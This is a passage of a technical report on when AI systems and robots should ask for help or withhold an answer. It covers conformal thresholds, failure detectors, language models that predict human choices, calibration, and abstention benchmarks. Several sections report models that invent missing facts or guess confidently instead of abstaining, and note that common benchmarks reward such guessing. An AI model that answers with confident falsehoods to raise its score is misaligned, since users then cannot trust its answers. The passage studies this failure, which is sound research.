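If the new request is drawn in the same way as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set is guaranteed to include the manager's reply at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the assistant's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the sets larger, and the assistant then asks more often.

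The 90% is an average over all requests, not just those the assistant answers alone. If it answers half the requests and all the failures are among them, up to 20% of its own replies could be wrong. Under this rule, the assistant also keeps asking about early Fridays, as it does under Chow's rule.

New contexts undermine the guarantee, because a request from the foreign office comes from a different distribution than the 19 domestic ones. The assistant can still send a confident but wrong reply without asking.

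KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with a language model, applies a rule much like the one above. The model generates several possible next steps, and the robot asks a person if more than one passes the threshold. ConformalDAgger (2025) instead uses conformal prediction to track uncertainty about the expert's actions, so that the learner can detect when the expert's policy has changed. An office assistant would need something similar if the manager became stricter after a budget cut.

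### Conformal thresholds for collecting demonstrations

CRSAIL, the method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control*, measures novelty instead of disagreement. It scores a context by its distance to the fifth-nearest context that the expert has already labelled. To set a threshold, the researchers let an early version of the imitator act, scored the contexts it visited, and chose a value that a share α of the scores exceeded. With 999 such contexts and α = 0.93, the threshold is the 70th smallest score.

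The imitator then practises for a whole episode. Afterwards, the expert labels only the contexts whose distance is above the threshold, and the imitator retrains. The expert never has to take over mid-episode, so this method suits simulators and fleets that can store contexts for later labelling, but not tasks where a mistake during the episode would be serious.

The researchers compared CRSAIL with earlier rules on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm, and hopping on one leg. The table shows each rule's queries as a percentage of DAgger's.

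| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pusher | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopper | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

For all three rules, the best reward in each run averaged between 97% and 112% of the expert's. CRSAIL was also more dependable on the pushing task, where every run reached at least 95% of the expert's reward, compared with only one in five ThriftyDAgger runs that started with 20,000 labelled contexts. CRSAIL did less well on the hopping task, where the expert usually fell after a few hops. The expert's records therefore mixed good and bad situations, and closeness to a recorded context was a less reliable sign of whether the imitator was doing well.

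At the chosen rate of α = 0.93, the early imitator would have triggered a query in about 93% of the contexts it visited. Over the whole of training, however, CRSAIL queried about 3% of contexts in the pendulum task and 28% in the pushing task. The rate fell because the imitator improved and the labelled contexts came to cover the areas it visited. The researchers acknowledge that the conformal guarantee does not strictly apply, since the policy keeps changing and successive contexts resemble each other. They also tried recalculating the threshold during training, but this kept the query rate nearly constant even as the imitator needed less help.

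Performance still depended on α. On the pushing task, every run reached expert level at the tested settings of α = 0.91 and above, but between 20% and 40% of runs failed to do so at α = 0.5. Choosing a low α to save the expert's time could therefore produce a worse imitator.

### Detecting failures while a robot runs

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which learn from large collections of demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks but 30–60% on new ones, so such a robot needs a way to detect that it is failing.

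SAFE is a small network that takes the robot model's internal features and estimates whether the current attempt will fail. It learns from both successful and failed attempts, and was tested on tasks left out of its training. The table gives the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher warning score than a successful one, averaged over several simulated benchmarks. Random scores would give 50%.

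| Warning signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability among the chosen action tokens | 56% | 62% |
| Variation between ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
| Distance from features of earlier attempts | 81% | 74% |
| SAFE (simplest version) | 81% | 78% |

The first row covers only the two models that produce such probabilities. SAFE scored 77% on new tasks with these two models, so it still does clearly better. It also adds less than a millisecond of computing per decision, while sampling ten actions made one of the models take more than twice as long.

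SAFE decides when to raise an alarm using a conformal threshold that changes during an attempt. It sets this threshold from successful attempts, so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, stay below it throughout. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even a 10% false-alarm rate can be a burden, because a robot that succeeds in 950 of 1,000 attempts could raise about 95 false alarms while failing only 50 times.

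Detectors can also raise the alarm too late. In two examples on a real robot arm, SAFE did so only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore evaluates its detector at each moment of an attempt, not just on the attempt as a whole, and measures when the detector first flags a failure.

Collecting failed attempts can damage a robot or its surroundings. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use only successful attempts. Their detector raises an alarm when two conditions hold for a short period:

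- The camera images are unfamiliar. To measure this, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed random network on familiar images. It does this badly on images unlike those it has learned from.
- The robot's sampled actions are scattered, with no clear plan. If half of them pass neatly to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, they vary widely but form two clear plans, so the score stays fairly low.

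Requiring both conditions prevents needless alarms when the robot meets a new scene it can handle or has several good options. In five simulated and real environments, this detector predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. But it might miss the failure with the moved coin, because a robot that has confidently learned the wrong goal can have a very clear plan, in which case the second condition never holds.

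Conformal thresholds also become unreliable when the robot's surroundings change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added reworded instructions and cluttered scenes to the attempts used to train SAFE and set its threshold, then tested it on a real arm with new objects, tasks, lighting and starting positions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

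| Detector | Robot model π0 | Robot model π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always raise an alarm | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE with varied attempts (SAFECAST) | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The varied attempts helped with both models, but with π0 a detector that always raised an alarm still scored higher, at 0.73. About 58% of attempts in that test must have failed for it to reach that score, and a robot that fails so often needs a person nearby anyway. The other detectors' scores are averages over nine threshold settings, and the detectors rarely raise an alarm at some of them. A well-chosen setting could therefore do better, but choosing it would require some knowledge of the new conditions.

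All these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it is acting as the demonstrator would. Suppose the coffee robot makes a good cup of coffee but breaks a vase on the way. If the detector was trained on whether coffee was made, its training data would count this attempt as a success. To change that, the people who label the attempts would have to anticipate such damage and count it as a failure.

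## Studies of language models that predict real people

In many of the experiments above, the demonstrator was a program that could answer any number of questions. People will answer only a limited number, and they sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Several research groups have nevertheless used language models to predict what real people choose, answer or judge.

These studies differ in what is new to the model when it is tested. Suppose the office assistant has learned from one manager's replies. It could be tested on a new manager who handles the same kinds of request, on a question the same manager has never faced, or on a new kind of situation, such as the first request from abroad. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence that the model would do well on the others.

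### Centaur and new people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. They trained it on Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They used behaviour cloning, with log loss computed only on the participants' choices, not on the instructions or feedback around them.

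The researchers held out 10% of the participants for testing. Before each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything the participant had seen and chosen so far, then assigned a probability to each option. Its average log loss was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the option the person chose. The loss was 0.58 (56%) for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 (57%) for specialised psychological models.

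The team then tried experiments that differed from the training data in other ways. Lower scores are better:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three slot machines instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain (logic questions based on a law school test) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

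Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the tasks offer different choices. Centaur had the best score in every row, but the models it was compared with were sometimes weak. With three slot machines, giving each one a probability of a third would score 1.10, so the specialised model's 0.98 was little better than guessing. That model's settings came from the two-machine task. Centaur was trained on Psych-101, which includes tasks with more than three options, so the three-machine task was not very different from its training data.

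### New experiments

Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a harder test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested them on new people and on 18 experiments outside the dataset. The last row of the table covers all 14 models, and the other rows cover the eight that are easiest to compare.

| | New people | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
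| Best log loss | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst log loss | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Trained models that beat the best untrained one | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Model size hardly mattered for predicting new people in familiar experiments. With suitable training settings, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the researchers' own 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur. Larger models were clearly better at predicting behavior in new experiments, where an untrained 14-billion-parameter model beat 11 of the 14 trained ones.

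More participants would probably not close this gap. For the largest model, four successive doublings of the training data reduced the loss on new people by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Every training set included all 160 experiments, so these figures do not measure the effect of a wider range of experiments.

Oh and Gobet started from models trained only to predict text. They cite a 2026 paper by Binz and others, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, which found that models match human behaviour less closely after the further training that turns them into useful assistants. A company that starts from a finished chatbot may therefore get a worse imitator.

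### Does Centaur use the task?

People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last choice, so a model can predict many of them without using the task. This would be a form of causal confusion, like an imitator learning to brake when the brake light is on. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat specialised models on some tasks even when given only the history of choices. On other tasks, Centaur without the history did worse than those models.

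Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order always to answer "J". Centaur predicted the participants' choices less well than with the original instructions, but still better than the specialised models in all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. However, the rest of the text showed participants who did not always answer "J", so disregarding the order could improve a model's predictions.

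Oh and Gobet repeated such tests with eight of their own models on 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

- Without the instructions, 84% of the advantage remained.
- When vague phrases such as "a shape" also replaced what participants saw and what feedback they got, the models did worse than random guessing.
- When only the choices and a list of the options remained, they did worse still.

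Past choices therefore cannot explain most of these models' accuracy, although Oh and Gobet confirm that they explain much of it in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models had never seen such vaguely worded prompts. The small effect of the instructions could still matter in an office. If a memo changes the travel rules, an assistant that relies mainly on past requests and replies may keep applying the old ones.

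Other critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that a model without cognitive mechanisms cannot lead to a theory of cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur always does the same task, continuing a story about someone in an experiment, but accepts that its predictions may keep improving. Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories of the mind, but suggest using them to estimate how predictable people's choices are within familiar experiments.

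An imitator needs to behave plausibly when conditions change, even if it cannot explain the person it copies. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) reports that Centaur's behaviour becomes wildly implausible after simple changes to experiments. *Science* (2025) reported similar criticism, including that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond faster than any human.

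### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

In its main tests, Centaur always saw the person's real earlier choices. An imitator that acts alone sees the results of its own choices instead. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two conditions in three tasks.

In one task, a slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates swap after 50 choices. People usually notice after several more choices and switch machines. A rule that repeats the last choice predicts most of a person's decisions, because people mostly stay with one machine, but it may never switch when it plays by itself. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple learning program in this task better than Llama did, yet when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Because the choices came from a program, the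 result is indirect evidence about people.

The teams disagree about another slot-machine task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur playing alone scored about as well as people (54.1 for Centaur, 52.8 for people) and explored to a similar extent. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of choices left did not affect Centaur's play the way it affects people's. Binz and colleagues compared total scores and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often the model chose the better machine at each point, which can differ from people's pattern even when the total scores are similar.

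The remaining task was a card-sorting test, absent from Centaur's fine-tuning data, in which participants must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. A specialised model did better than Centaur at both predicting choices and playing alone, and Centaur made many more errors than people do.

### Simulating people from interviews

Psych-101 contains no one who took part in several different experiments, so researchers can't use it to test whether knowing how a person behaves in one setting helps predict what they do in another. That test requires a lot of information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, games and experiments, and repeated them about two weeks later.

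The original analysis used GPT-4o, and the current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. The model receives information about one person, excluding their answers to the test questions, and predicts how that person would answer them. The table shows its accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and lives.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
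| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts, such as age and politics | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. The researchers removed questions that closely matched the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

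Park and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% on people outside its training data. Prediction was slightly easier in this test, despite the smaller model, because the model had already seen the questions in training.

The interview and survey did not improve predictions when participants played five games for real money, making decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players stayed closer than real ones to the choices that earn the most money.

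Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but may not show how they act under particular incentives. The office assistant avoids part of this problem because it learns from what the manager did, unlike a simulation based on an interview about her principles.

### How consistent are the people themselves?

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. For Park and colleagues' best simulation this gives 72.8/79.5, or 92%. The 2024 version of their study reported 85% on this measure, as Peng, Gui and colleagues note in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). These figures should be compared with the 75% (59.3/79.5) that a model would score by predicting the most common answer for everyone.

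The retest rate is also not a strict upper limit. Suppose the manager approves a certain type of request 70% of the time, with no visible pattern. Two of her decisions will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always predicts approval will be right 70% of the time, while a faithful imitator, which approves 70% of the requests at random, will match her only 58% of the time. The retest rate is therefore a natural target for a faithful imitator, and a higher score may mean that the model has replaced her varied decisions with her most common one.

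The retest rate can rise because some people repeat an answer they remember giving, and it can fall because others change their minds. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) partly addresses these problems by scoring each prediction separately against a person's answers from each of two survey waves.

### Digital twins in new studies

In this field, a digital twin is a language model that answers as a specific person, using that person's data. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to over 500 questions from more than 2,000 Americans. Twins built from these answers reached 87% of the retest benchmark on questions the researchers had held back.

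Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods. Altogether, 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes. Each twin received its person's full set of earlier answers and then answered the new questions. The researchers compared these twins with versions that had less information:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
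|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629, so a score of 0.748 is only 0.119 better than random. The difference between full twins and twins given only demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

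The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. The full data clearly raised it, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the questions differed. Park and colleagues tested established survey questions about attitudes and gave their simulations related survey answers or an interview. Many of the new studies used material that the earlier questions did not cover. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. With demographic facts alone, their simulated answers matched those of a generic simulation 75% of the time and those of the real person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey, the match with the generic simulation was 64% and the match with the real person was 73%. Better models and richer data can therefore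 make simulations more individual, at least on survey questions.

The 2026 benchmarks still leave open the hardest case, which is predicting responses to truly new concepts or future interventions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) uses Twin-2K-500 data to study when twins could let researchers survey fewer people, but it acknowledges that its results do not show whether twins would work in this case. The results also do not rule out that the models saw the classic test materials during training.

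### Matching a group and predicting a person

Suppose 70 of 100 employees support a new leave policy. A simulation that answers "yes" for 70 people chosen at random gets the level of support right, but on average it predicts only 58 of the 100 individual answers correctly. If it answers "yes" for everyone, it predicts 70 answers correctly but overestimates support at 100%. The best method for predicting individual answers can thus be poor for estimating overall support, and vice versa.

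Correlations can also hide this difference. Nearly everyone rates a pay rise above a pay cut, so if a simulation gives everyone the same answers, those answers can still correlate strongly with each person's answers across questions, but they cannot show which people care most about pay. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore reports one correlation across questions for each person and another across people for each task. The 0.197 in Peng and colleagues' study is a correlation across people.

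The twins were also inaccurate at predicting group averages. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Estimating the human average from a random sample of about ten people would give a similar error.

Simulated experiments can put effects in the right order but get their sizes wrong. In five experiments, Park and colleagues' best simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, though the simulated and real effect sizes correlated at 0.92. A researcher could use such a simulation to guess which of several effects is largest, but would recruit too few people if they trusted its effect sizes.

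Twins could still make a survey of real people more precise. If twin and human answers have a correlation of r, a simple statistical adjustment can reduce the variance of a survey average by at most a fraction r². At r = 0.197, this is about 4%, equivalent to adding 40 people to a survey of 1,000. The adjustment would also require collecting the 500 answers used to build each twin.

### Error bars for simulated surveys

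A simulated survey can look far more precise than it is. If 60% of 10,000 simulated employees answer "yes" to a question, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 59% to 61%. But adding more simulated answers only improves the estimate of the model's average answer, which may differ from the real employees' average.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, calibrate the number of simulated answers, k, using similar questions that real people have already answered. They build an interval for each of these questions from k simulated answers, and choose k so that the intervals are wide enough to be reliable.

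| Simulated answers used (k) | 95% interval if 60% answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 25 | 41% to 79% |

If intervals based on 100 answers miss the human result too often on past questions, but those based on 25 do not, the company should use 25 answers. The model is then about as informative as 25 human respondents on questions of this kind, and the interval of 41% to 79% is wide enough that the company may prefer to ask its staff.

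The method depends on past questions that resemble the new one. Surveys about domestic leave might give narrow intervals that are wrong for a question about moving abroad. The intervals also describe a population, so they do not measure a model's uncertainty about one person.

### Trust or Escalate

A model can also withhold individual predictions. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied models that compare two texts, such as two chatbot answers, and predict which one most human raters would prefer. The model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The researchers choose a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the cases the model answers, and find the threshold from comparisons that people have already judged:

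1. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it.
2. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. This is the rate at which so few disagreements would occur by luck only 10% of the time.
3. If the upper limit is no higher than 10%, lower the threshold and repeat.
4. When the limit goes above 10%, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

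Here is how this might work with 500 judged comparisons:

| Threshold | Cases answered | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | passes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | passes |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | fails |

The model would use a threshold of 0.90 and answer 40% of cases. At 0.85 the observed rate is below 10%, but that could easily be luck. Jung and colleagues prove that the chosen threshold meets the target with at least 90% probability, whichever model makes the predictions. This guarantee covers the cases the model answers, whereas the conformal prediction guarantee for the office assistant was an average over all requests.

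Coverage depends on how well confidence separates good predictions from bad ones. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced this gap to 9.5 points by simulating five raters, which meant prompting the model five times, each time with five examples of preferences, and averaging the probabilities. When they gave the examples random labels, the gap was still only 11.3 points, so most of the improvement on this dataset came from averaging several prompts, not from imitating real raters.

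To save money, the full method starts with a small model, Mistral-7B, and passes a case to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 if the previous model is not confident enough. If GPT-4 isn't confident either, the method abstains. The researchers repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Task and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 answers everything | 100% | 0% |
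| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 answers if its confidence is at least 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | Full method | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4 answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4 answers if its confidence is at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Full method | 63.2% | 91.0% |

For chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people on 78.5% of all cases. The full method agreed with them on 85.8% of the cases it answered, but left more than a third of all cases undecided. With a lower target of 80% agreement, a cheaper version of the method answered 77.6% of cases.

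The method tended to abstain where people were divided. On average, 81.5% of raters chose the majority answer in the cases it skipped, compared with 90.2% in the cases it answered. Abstaining in such cases makes sense when the aim is to predict the majority answer, but, like Chow's rule, it is less suited to imitating one manager faithfully.

Jung and colleagues also set the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. The change in context was mild, since the questions came from the same platform. The proof assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution.

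The same rule could determine when a simulated person should answer. Park and colleagues had their simulations of 200 participants give a probability for every answer option, and the rule can use these probabilities as confidence scores. Setting the rule's threshold also requires real answers to similar questions. The office manager's past replies could supply these for domestic requests, but she would have to answer a few hundred foreign requests herself before anyone could set a threshold for those.

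## Tests of whether language models know when to withhold an answer

A rule that withholds doubtful answers needs a score for how doubtful each answer is. Language models produce one automatically, because they give every possible next token a probability. How useful that probability is depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict human text, so it is a behaviour-cloned imitator of the people who wrote it. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further to answer users.

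### Confidence before and after chat training

Base models tend to be well calibrated because they train with log loss. Suppose a base model is right on 70% of two-option questions but gives each of its answers a probability of 90%. Its average loss is 0.76. If it gave each answer 70% instead, the loss would fall to 0.61, so training pushes the probability towards the true rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this argument. It also reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration in the base model and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

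A calibrated base model can still state falsehoods. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to learn them one by one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If there are 100 million examples and 20% of them state a fact that appears only once, their formula gives an error rate of at least 18% for birthdays, even if every example is true. The model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but it would then match its training text less well, since people who write down a birthday usually know it.

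Chat training changes the probabilities that models give to their answers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, asked 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. In a summary of a 2025 version of the study, which covers 15 models, Plaut contrasts the results with earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that base models are well calibrated and become better calibrated as they become more capable.

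### A poor probability can still be a good ranking

Suppose an office assistant built on an overconfident chat model replies to 100 requests:

| Stated confidence | Replies | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The average confidence is 96%, but only 75% of the replies are right. If an interruption is a tenth as bad as a wrong reply, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.9, and the assistant sends all 100 replies, for a loss of 25. With a threshold of 0.97, it would send only the first 50, two of which are wrong, and ask about the other 50, for a loss of 7. The higher threshold reduces the loss because the stated confidence, though badly wrong as a probability, puts the replies in the right order.

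Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh measured this ordering by the chance that a right answer has a higher probability than a wrong one. Random scores would give 50%, and the assistant above would get 84%, counting ties as half. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the five datasets:

| Chat model | Questions answered correctly | Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
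| Falcon 7B | 29% | 52% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 86% |

More accurate models generally ranked their answers better, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. Chat training therefore seems to distort information about uncertainty without erasing it.

The researchers turned the ranking into a rule for abstaining by setting thresholds from only 20 questions whose answers had already been marked right or wrong. The thresholds raised the models' scores substantially when wrong answers lost one or two points and abstentions scored zero. But each question had only one correct answer, unlike many requests to the manager.

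*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a method that keeps adjusting the threshold while the system is in use, using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. The method gives a weight to each of many possible thresholds and draws one at random for each question. If an answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets a thumbs-down, every threshold up to 0.8 loses weight, because each would have let the answer through.

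Their guarantee holds even if the questions change arbitrarily. The error rate among the answers given can exceed its target by at most order √(ln H / T), where H is the number of thresholds and T the number of questions. For 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 questions, this is about 3 percentage points, ignoring constants. However, the method receives feedback on an answer only after sending it, so it could help the office assistant recover from a first week of mistakes with the foreign office but would not prevent those mistakes.

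### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Chat training could also teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

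Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses k points. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). For a test to reward answers only above a confidence of t, it should deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The table gives the expected score of a guess under four deductions:

| Chance of being right | No deduction | 1 point (t = 50%) | 3 points (t = 75%) | 9 points (t = 90%) |
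|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper lists a deduction of 2 points for t = 75%, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule on a different scale, where a deduction of 9 points corresponds to an abstention cost of c = 0.1.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. If two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing, and would get a quarter of the rest right by guessing, the one that guesses scores 70 on such a benchmark and the one that abstains scores 60. Deducting one point for each wrong answer would lower the guessing model's score to 40 and leave the other's at 60.

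Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) will help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They propose that those benchmarks deduct points for errors and state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. Otherwise, a model has to guess how cautious to be, because the best level of caution depends on the size of the deduction. They argue from incentives rather than from an experiment in which new scoring rules made a model more cautious.

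### Questions that lack an answer

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the dog's weight is not stated. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or asked for the missing detail.

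Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing information. Among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average.

DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, had abstention scores 24% lower on average than the ordinary chat models they started from. Their scores were lower even in maths and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. The models often invented the missing fact. Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

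The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. As with the probabilities of chat models, the information seems to be present but does not control the answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Training on example replies, and then on pairs of replies with one marked as better, improved abstention in most scenarios, but not when the question left out necessary context. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced abstention. This fits the argument about scoring, because this training rewards correct answers but not a justified "I don't know".

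A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without adding many needless abstentions. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe current models. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

### How often leading models guess in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

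The current version has 3,000 private questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate was 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

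Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy, with 79% of answers correct at maximum effort. Its net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 67. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 57%. The table compares it with two invented models:

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
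|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
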